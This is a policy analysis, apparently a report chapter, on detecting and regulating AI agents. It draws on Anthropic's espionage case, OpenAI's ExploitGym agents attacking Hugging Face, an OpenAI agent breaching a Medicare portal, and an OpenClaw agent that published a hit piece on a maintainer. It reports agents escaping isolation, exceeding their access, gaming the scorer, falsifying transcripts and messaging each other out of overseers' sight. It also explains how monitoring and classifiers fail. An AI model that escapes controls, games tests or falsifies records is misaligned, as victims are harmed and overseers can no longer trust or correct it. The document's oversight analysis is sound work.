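|---|---|
| Not published | The group starts using Claude |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects the campaign |
| The next ten days | Anthropic investigates, bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its account |

Without a starting date, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long detection took. The company says only that the cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

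At its peak, the campaign sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining something to a reader. These patterns are good evidence that software was driving the work. A lawful coding agent can produce them too, so Anthropic had to look at the content to see that the work was criminal.

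The logged content was partly unreliable because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A transcript may therefore describe a theft that never happened, so an investigator has to check it against the victim's records.

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The report names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own systems. It doesn't explain why Anthropic attributes the group to China, or how it calculated that the model did 80–90% of the work by itself. Some of this secrecy protects the victims. But Anthropic also sells the model, and the same report recommends AI to security teams for defence. Anthropic's admission that spies used its model is fairly credible, but the 80–90% estimate needs independent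 evidence.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many began exchanging messages through an internal software service. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

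According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the dates below also come from that report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first known message to other agents, during training |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
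| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken administrator control of the internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
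| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring software flagged the activity and that it had a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could work out what the attacker had done, and that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not which model the system used or who was running it. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the log because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

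OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

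OpenAI therefore took about nine days to discover that its agents had run commands on Hugging Face's systems. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator access across several groups of machines. A provider has to respond within hours to interrupt an attack this fast.

### Why the warnings didn't prevent the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from ordinary security monitoring of its networks and systems. On 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Just over a week later, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, while the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the messages mattered. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging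 Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

The agents' transcripts contained much clearer evidence. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, and one agent that discovered the message board wrote "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI had mostly monitored this reasoning when its staff used models for coding, not during research tests. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

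That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. The June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning and still let the agents continue. The more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring of this kind may also become less effective. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

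OpenAI also says that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. It had turned them off because the assigned task was itself hacking. A classifier that recognises hacking can't tell whether an agent has moved from a practice target to a real company unless it also knows which targets the agent is allowed to attack.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, interrupted the attack, but OpenAI's monitoring helped interrupt what the agents did next. On 19 July, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Anthropic also interrupted the espionage campaign by banning accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It hasn't said how many of the remaining targets the bans protected.

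### What the investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine its records, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

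The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow how the work spread. One agent issued an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it instructed often delegated parts of the work to others. The researchers could not have seen this organisation from Hugging Face's log alone, because it recorded only what the agents did there.

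The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them. A record of the agents' reasoning could therefore be as important to a court or regulator as a record of their actions.

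However, most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate the times. They think they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they relied on other AI agents to read most of the material, and some of these reading agents' mistakes went unnoticed for some time. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

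More seriously, the agents had tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contain places where an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples they found were small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless they describe different records. Agents had also gained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The researchers think it unlikely that agents deleted or changed messages there, but they can't rule it out. A law that relied on logs would need to require copies that the agent can't reach.

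### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government considered the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

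The harm was small, but the case is a useful test of detection because no victim reported it. The following dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
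| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The company found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search of its old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

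This is the strongest evidence in the three cases for keeping logs. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost the June transcript on about 19 July, a day before it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. But searching the logs is expensive. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

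These records came from OpenAI's own tests, so keeping them raises fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations. The two are also separate legal questions. A law could require companies to keep long records of the agents they run themselves without requiring such records for everyone who uses a chatbot.

### What identity checks would have changed

Know-your-customer rules assume that the provider and the operator are separate parties. When OpenAI tested its own models, it had no customer to identify and no outside account to close. It knew that its own staff had started the tests, but it didn't know what the agents were doing.

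Checks at Hugging Face wouldn't have helped either, because the agents used real users' credentials, which someone had exposed online. As with stolen API keys, the account names would have led investigators to innocent people.

The espionage campaign is a better argument for identity checks. The hackers lied to Claude about who they were, and Claude had no way to check. If Anthropic had reserved this kind of security work for firms it had vetted, the group would have needed to impersonate a real company, set up a convincing false one or steal somebody's access. A state-backed group could probably manage any of these, but it would have taken more effort than lying in a prompt. Anthropic doesn't say what identity details it held for the accounts, so it is unclear whether ordinary checks had already failed.

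When the provider runs the agents itself, a duty to supervise them would be more useful than a duty to identify customers. A law could require the company to monitor its agents throughout each large test and to name a person responsible for the test, with the power and the obligation to stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI had enough information to stop the test, and an enforceable duty to supervise might have led its staff to do so.

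### What outside access to logs would change

Wijk and colleagues' investigation shows some of the benefits of outside access. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this set's limitations, OpenAI gave them a second, overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simpler and broader search. The researchers say this substantially improved their understanding.

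But the researchers had this access only because OpenAI agreed to it. They spent six days at the company over three visits and could not search its systems directly. Their remit largely excluded OpenAI's alerts, its decisions to continue testing, and the later attack on its own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

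Critics found these terms too restrictive. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who wants "dozens of properly independent people" to have as much time and access as they need. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison seems too strong for the transcripts, since most of them survived, but it is fair about the time the researchers had. A public investigator with legal powers could choose which records to examine and ask why staff let the test continue.

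Outside access could also help identify an attacker sooner. During its investigation, Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's internal software service. Investigators could send clues like this to AI providers and require an answer, much as they ask banks about named suspects. The duty to answer would have to cover agents that the provider runs itself. In this case a quick answer would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but it might have let OpenAI stop them before they broke into its own systems on 19 July.

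None of this would make outside investigators fast enough to interrupt an attack. The logs in a case like GTG-1002 are also more sensitive than a company's records of its own tests, because they come from customers' accounts and may contain data stolen from victims. An investigator could reasonably need a warrant for those logs, whereas a regulator could inspect the test records without reading any customer's conversations.

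### What a reporting duty would change

According to Nolan, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. California also has a 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident". The law firm O'Melveny says these are mainly incidents in which someone dies or is injured or a catastrophic risk materialises, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires reports to state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model, so internal use is not automatically exempt.

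Deception is the category closest to the Hugging Face case, since agents tried to make their transcripts misleading. But OpenAI found that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and it found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events.

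If a reporting duty had covered the Medicare breach, a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A two-day deadline would have expired 27 days before the email. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the incident. A deadline would not have made OpenAI tell Hugging Face any sooner, because it did so on the day it made the connection. Reporting the earlier warnings might have helped, but only with a short deadline, because 15 days from the alert of 5 July was 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

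The reporting duty would also need a designated recipient. OpenAI sent its Medicare email to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips, where nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four more days to confirm the flaw. A report to a regulator might reach the right officials sooner, but it wouldn't protect the victim unless the regulator or the company also told the victim directly.

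Companies have a reason to wait, because early reports are often wrong or incomplete. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone. He added that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information", and the company said it would welcome mandatory reporting. A short first notice, followed by a fuller report, would address most of his original concern. The law would still need a threshold for seriousness, or regulators might receive as many defensive reports from AI companies as FinCEN does from banks.

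Voluntary disclosure hasn't been reliable. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki as another message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when, so it's unclear whether the European deadline worked. The report does suggest that OpenAI may give a regulator with legal powers information that it would withhold from a legislator making a voluntary request.

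A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through an expensive search that nobody had required, which led to a public apology and a government investigation. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had not found any similar cases involving Australian government websites. That may well be true, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing how thoroughly Anthropic searched. A reporting duty would therefore work better if companies also had to monitor their own agents and search past records after a serious incident.

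## Personal agents that run continuously, and how a provider could tell which are prohibited

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Its owner messages it through an app such as Signal or Telegram, and it can read her email, keep her calendar and run commands on her computer, even while she sleeps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025, and by March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects they like. A limit on unsupervised agents would often apply to software like this, which a private person uses for ordinary work through a single account.

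### What the provider receives from a personal agent

OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer or a server she rents, but the model usually runs at a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. If she asks the agent to watch for a cheaper train ticket, OpenClaw sets a timer on her machine. Each time the timer goes off, OpenClaw sends the provider a request containing the agent's standing instructions, its notes, a list of tools and a reminder to check the price. The model calls a web search tool, reads the result and stops if the price hasn't changed. The provider receives a series of short conversations. It can't see the timer or tell whether the owner reads the agent's messages.

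The agent's memory is also on her machine. According to one OpenClaw agent's instructions, the model starts each session fresh and its files are its memory. So today's conversation may not include yesterday's, and the provider may have no text that connects them. Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty with API requests in general, so their study of agent autonomy couldn't show how single actions combined into longer tasks.

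Linking requests should be easier for a personal agent than for an app with thousands of users. An owner who uses her own API key has the account to herself, so the provider can at least put her requests in chronological order. If she uses the same key for a coding assistant, the two sets of requests will be mixed. It is harder to tell from the requests whether anyone is supervising the agent.

### Anthropic's restrictions on outside agent software

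Anthropic sells Claude through flat monthly subscriptions as well as through its API. A subscription is cheaper for someone whose agent works all day. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) notes that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. During 2026 Anthropic tried several times to stop customers from running other companies' agent software on their subscriptions, or to charge them extra for it. These attempts test in practice whether a provider can recognise a type of client.

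In January, Anthropic blocked programs that imitated Claude Code to get subscription prices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, as saying the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. Shihipar acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts by mistake.

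Anthropic then told subscribers that from 4 April they could no longer use their subscription limits for outside harnesses, including OpenClaw. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes the company saying these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Customers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

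The new rule required Anthropic to tell the programs apart, and Anthropic made mistakes. One subscriber who was using Claude Code itself had to pay extra because his project contained the text "HERMES.md". Another user reported that Claude Code refused requests or charged more if a recent entry in a project's history mentioned OpenClaw in a certain format. Only some of the people who tried to reproduce this succeeded. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, quotes an Anthropic employee who called the problem "a bug with the third-party harness detection" and promised refunds. Claude Code adds recent project history to the model's instructions, and the detector apparently treated words in that history as evidence of which program the customer was running.

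In May, Anthropic announced that it would allow outside agents on subscriptions again but bill them to a separate monthly credit. It paused this plan on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) stated then that outside apps would still draw on customers' ordinary subscription limits, and an October update kept that arrangement. However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page still forbids outside developers from offering Claude logins in their own products or routing their users' requests through subscription accounts, and the company reserves the right to enforce this without notice. The two pages leave it unclear what an individual may do with OpenClaw and her own subscription.

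Anthropic could evidently recognise some outside software, since the change in April affected some customers' bills. A regulator should be cautious about relying on this, though. The errors suggest that the method depended at least partly on telltale words, and OpenClaw's code is public, so an agent's owner can change those words. A ban would give owners more reason to do so. In April, customers could keep their agents by paying the API price, but the owner of a prohibited agent would have no lawful way to keep running it.

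A provider that recognised OpenClaw also couldn't tell from that alone how closely the user supervised it, so banning the program would block careful users as well as careless ones.

A government can restrict a program by name without help from the provider. In March 2026 Chinese authorities told state agencies, state-owned companies and banks not to run OpenClaw on office computers. Employers can enforce such a rule because they control the computers and can check what is on them, but this method doesn't work for an agent on someone's laptop at home.

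### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) reports that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, published under the name MJ Rathbun, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

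At first nobody knew who was running the account. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how Shambaugh, with a reader's help, collected the account's public GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He considered the activity pattern good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously, though he added that somebody could have told it at the start to retaliate.

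The operator came forward anonymously within about a week, and Shambaugh published parts of the operator's statement in a follow-up. The agent was an OpenClaw program with its own accounts, running on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps a program away from its owner's files). The operator had set up scheduled reminders for it to look for projects, fix errors and answer comments. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

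The statement describes very light supervision. The operator usually sent the agent "five to ten word replies", and when it reported a comment from another programmer, the operator often answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's instructions contained no order to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, but they told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and shouldn't back down when it was right.

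Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He was the target of the post, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility, including the speed of the writing and the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. The operator's statement is weak evidence because nobody can verify it and the operator had a reason to deny involvement.

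The operator remains unnamed. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. By then, the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

A provider's logs could have been more useful than these clues. The model presumably wrote the post word for word, so the company that ran it could have searched its stored outputs for a sentence from the post and found the account. Using several providers would not have prevented this, since an investigator could have sent the same sentence to each company and needed only one match. The surrounding conversation might also have shown whether the operator asked for the attack. These searches would have worked only if the provider had kept the content and the operator hadn't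 disguised the account.

The search would start from a known harm, as an investigation with bank records usually does. A provider would have found it much harder to notice the agent before it attacked anyone, because it was only proposing corrections to scientific software, which thousands of programmers use agents to do every day.

### Four signals and their innocent explanations

Running time is an obvious signal, given the 59 hours of activity. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025, and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. A job that lasts for days would therefore stand out in Claude Code.

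But on the API the provider sees only how long an account is active, and many lawful accounts are active for a long time. A research group might test a model on 50,000 exam questions over a weekend and check the results on Monday. Long hours are common even among people at their desks, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. An operator who switches providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, also leaves gaps in each company's record.

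Regular intervals are better evidence that a timer started the work, because a person rarely sends a message at exactly ten past every hour, all night. However, the most regular programs are often the most harmless, so a search for regular timing would find many harmless agents. In Anthropic's study, "heartbeat" checks, in which an agent confirms at intervals that a system is working, averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores, but only 1.1 for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk.

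The timing signal also disappears easily. An owner can add random delays to the timer, and some agents run at irregular times without any attempt at disguise. When Shambaugh plotted MJ Rathbun's activity by time of day, he concluded that the pattern mostly reflected the habits of American users, because the agent was often responding to them. An agent that answers its owner's customers will also be busy during the customers' working hours.

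Tool calls give the provider more evidence because they show what the agent is trying to do. A call to publish a blog post deserves more attention than a call to read one. But MJ Rathbun published through GitHub's ordinary command-line program, and a coding agent whose developer approves each change before letting it upload would send the provider much the same commands. Software engineering, the work such agents do, accounted for nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

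Tool calls would be more useful to a provider if the law regulated particular actions. A legislature could require approval before an agent signs a contract or deletes a company's records, and the provider could look for those calls. Few of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so the provider would have far fewer to examine. But the law would cover only certain decisions and would no longer prohibit unsupervised agents in general.

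The absence of human messages comes closest to the legal question, but a lawful system can also run without them. An accounts department might have a model read incoming invoices and propose payments overnight, then have a clerk review every proposed payment in another program the next morning. The clerk never writes to the model, so the transcript looks like that of a system that nobody checks.

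An agent's transcripts can also contain human messages when a human barely supervises it. If the API traffic included the operator's short replies, a classifier might have counted MJ Rathbun as having a human in the loop, even though those replies told the agent to stop asking. Messages from people who aren't directing the agent can also mislead a classifier. Some transcripts in Anthropic's study contained such messages, including a comment submitted for the model to moderate. An owner who wanted to deceive the provider could have a second program write approvals and insert them as if they came from her.

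Experienced users weaken this signal further. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person, compared with 67% for the most complex ones. The company thinks this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical in a long job. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Willison (2026) reports that "auto mode", in which Claude can continue without asking each time, is now the default on several paid plans. A lack of approvals in the transcript may therefore only mean that the user kept the default settings.

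An alternative is to examine the software that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the program that decides when to call the model and what to do with the answer. An inspector could see in the code whether the agent must wait for approval before it sends an email, but not whether the person approving it has read it. The inference provider doesn't have this code, so the method would suit certification or investigations better than traffic monitoring.

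Research on traffic offers some help with the narrower task of linking accounts whose requests come from the same software. Khilar's timing experiments, discussed in connection with reseller networks, did this, but they didn't test whether a person was supervising the software.

### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if prohibited agents were rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which run prohibited agents. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful accounts:

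- 1,000 prohibited accounts × 95% = 950 true alarms
- 9,999,000 lawful accounts × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many agents a future law would prohibit, but they show how strongly the share of correct alarms depends on the false-alarm rate.

| Lawful accounts flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
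|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a flagged customer is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. That could justify asking her questions, but not closing her account.

Even the first row is probably optimistic. People who only chat with a model are easy to clear, so nearly all the false alarms would fall on customers who run lawful agents. If there are 500,000 such customers, 10,000 false alarms would affect 2% of them, so the detector would have to recognise adequate supervision in 98% of lawful agents while still catching 95% of the prohibited ones. That looks very difficult with the signals described above.

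Combining signals helps less when the signals tend to occur together. Before the provider looks at any traffic, the odds that an account is prohibited are 1 to 9,999. Raising those to even odds takes evidence about 10,000 times more common among prohibited accounts than among lawful ones. Four independent signals, each ten times more common among prohibited accounts, would be enough, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. But long running time, regular intervals and a lack of human messages aren't independent. A scheduled program that checks a shop's website all night will show all three, so after the first signal the others add little.

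The result would also change if prohibited agents were common. With 100,000 of them among the 10 million accounts, the detector in the first row would raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. A broad law could make prohibited agents this common by banning much of what people already do with agents. More of the detector's alarms would then be correct, but the provider would have to act against 95,000 customers, many of whom might be using agents for harmless tasks such as checking train prices.

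False alarms add up if the provider repeats the search. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of lawful accounts each month, and different ones each time, it would flag about 12,000 within a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual but lawful accounts repeatedly. The provider could reduce these repeats by recording which customers it had already checked, as long as it checked them again when their use changed.

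How the provider responds to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. In the first example, it would have about 11,000 cases. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 5,500 hours, or fewer than three full-time employees for a year. A large provider could afford those employees. They could ask each customer what the agent does and who supervises it, and allow time for an answer before restricting anything.

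Automatic bans are much harder to defend, and users of personal agents already complain about them. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, customers say they lost access to Google's coding product for connecting outside agents. These are the customers' own accounts. One asks Google to slow down heavy users instead of banning them permanently, which is sensible because a temporary limit would relieve the strain on the system and do less damage if the provider had made a mistake.

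Reviewing individual cases would also give up some of the privacy that Anthropic's study preserved. Its researchers could not read the API data, and their system left out groups of activity involving too few customers. These protections are appropriate for a survey, but they would hide the kind of rare deployments an enforcer would want to find. To act against a customer, someone at the company would probably have to read at least some of that customer's conversations.

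### Agents that identify themselves

A law could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring agents to identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses how identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible, according to Anthropic's summary of related research. An identifier could work like a car's number plate. The owner would register the agent under her name and receive a code, which the agent would present to the provider and the websites it uses. The public wouldn't see her name, but an investigator with a good reason could get it from the register.

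Such a system would have suited the Shambaugh case. GitHub could have required a code when the agent opened its account, and Shambaugh could have reported the attack without studying the agent's working hours. The operator could still have stayed anonymous to Shambaugh, but not to an investigator. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. While looking for the operator, he suggested that the person could prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A register could use a similar test to confirm that an applicant controls the agent.

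Registration could also cover supervision, by having the owner name the person responsible for the agent and say how that person can stop it. The register couldn't prove that this person was paying attention, but it would give investigators someone to question and websites someone to contact. Having such a contact would have been useful during the six days when MJ Rathbun continued to run.

The main weakness is that an owner who plans to break the law can leave the code out. Her agent would then have to pass as a person or as ordinary software, which is often easy. Websites could demand proof of identity from every visitor without a code, but then people who don't use agents would lose their anonymity. A narrower duty seems better. A site could require a code from accounts that openly act as agents and treat a concealed agent as a breach of its rules, without checking everybody in advance.

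The code could also be false or misleading. A person might borrow another agent's code, or attach an agent's code to something she wrote. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Cryptographic signatures would make a code harder to copy, but they couldn't show whether a model or its owner had chosen the words.

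Identifiers would have a more modest use for the inference provider. It could log the agent's identifier with the time of each request, which would link the traffic to a registered owner even when requests came through a reseller. It could also separate the traffic of two agents on one account. The provider could do both without judging from a conversation how closely someone was supervising the agent.

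Businesses are asking for something similar for commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) describes growing calls for "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled on banks' customer checks, as agents begin to buy things on people's behalf. A shop needs to know that an agent has its owner's permission to pay. The owner might have given that permission weeks earlier and not be supervising the agent now, but one system of identifiers could help to check both permission and supervision.

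Identifiers could also help large companies shut out competitors. Amazon has changed its website's code to keep out rival agents, and a reliable identifier would make them easier to block. In June 2026, Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was preparing a bill that partly addresses this problem. PYMNTS, citing The Information's report on a draft, says the bill could protect people's ability to send an outside agent to a service such as Facebook Marketplace, and that it also mentions the confidentiality of users' personal information. None of the reported provisions would make inference providers identify their customers, keep logs or look for unsupervised agents. But if a law required websites to admit outside agents, the websites would have a stronger case for asking who was responsible for each one.

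## Open-weight models served by other hosts

Anthropic and OpenAI can cut a customer off because they control who may run their models. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it, alter it or sell access to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers who publish a model permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. Many people want open models for lawful reasons. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patients' data to the developer, and nobody else can change or retire the model it depends on.

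The owner of an agent can use an open-weight model in three ways, which leave very different records.

| Where the model runs | Who could identify the user | Who could log prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial host's service | The host, or the aggregator that passes on the requests | The host and the aggregator |
| A rented machine | The cloud company | Normally only the user |
| The user's own hardware | Nobody | Only the user |

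### Commercial hosts

Like OpenAI, a commercial host has the customer's account and receives every prompt, so a law could give it the same duties, even though it usually didn't train the model. The law would have to apply to companies that sell inference, because a duty on companies that develop models would miss most hosts. A voluntary White House framework has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it provides for reviews of certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

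Hosts are harder to regulate than closed providers because many unconnected companies can sell the same model. OpenRouter, an aggregator, offers more than 400 models from over 80 hosts through one account. A customer can usually switch models by changing a name in the code, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. Unless the customer chooses a host, OpenRouter picks one by price and availability, so an agent's requests for the same model may go to different companies, each of which would see only some of them. A request made late in a task would still contain most of the task's history, but no host could tell how long the agent had been running or how regularly it worked.

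An aggregator such as OpenRouter can see the requests it routes to every host. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's records, it logs each request's time, model, host and number of tokens, and whether the request used tool calling. It also knows the customer's billing location. An aggregator is therefore a better place than any single host for identity checks and metadata logs, but it is less useful for examining content. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of prompts and responses by topic, with the customer's consent, and the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In an agent's request, those characters may well be the wrapper's standing instructions.

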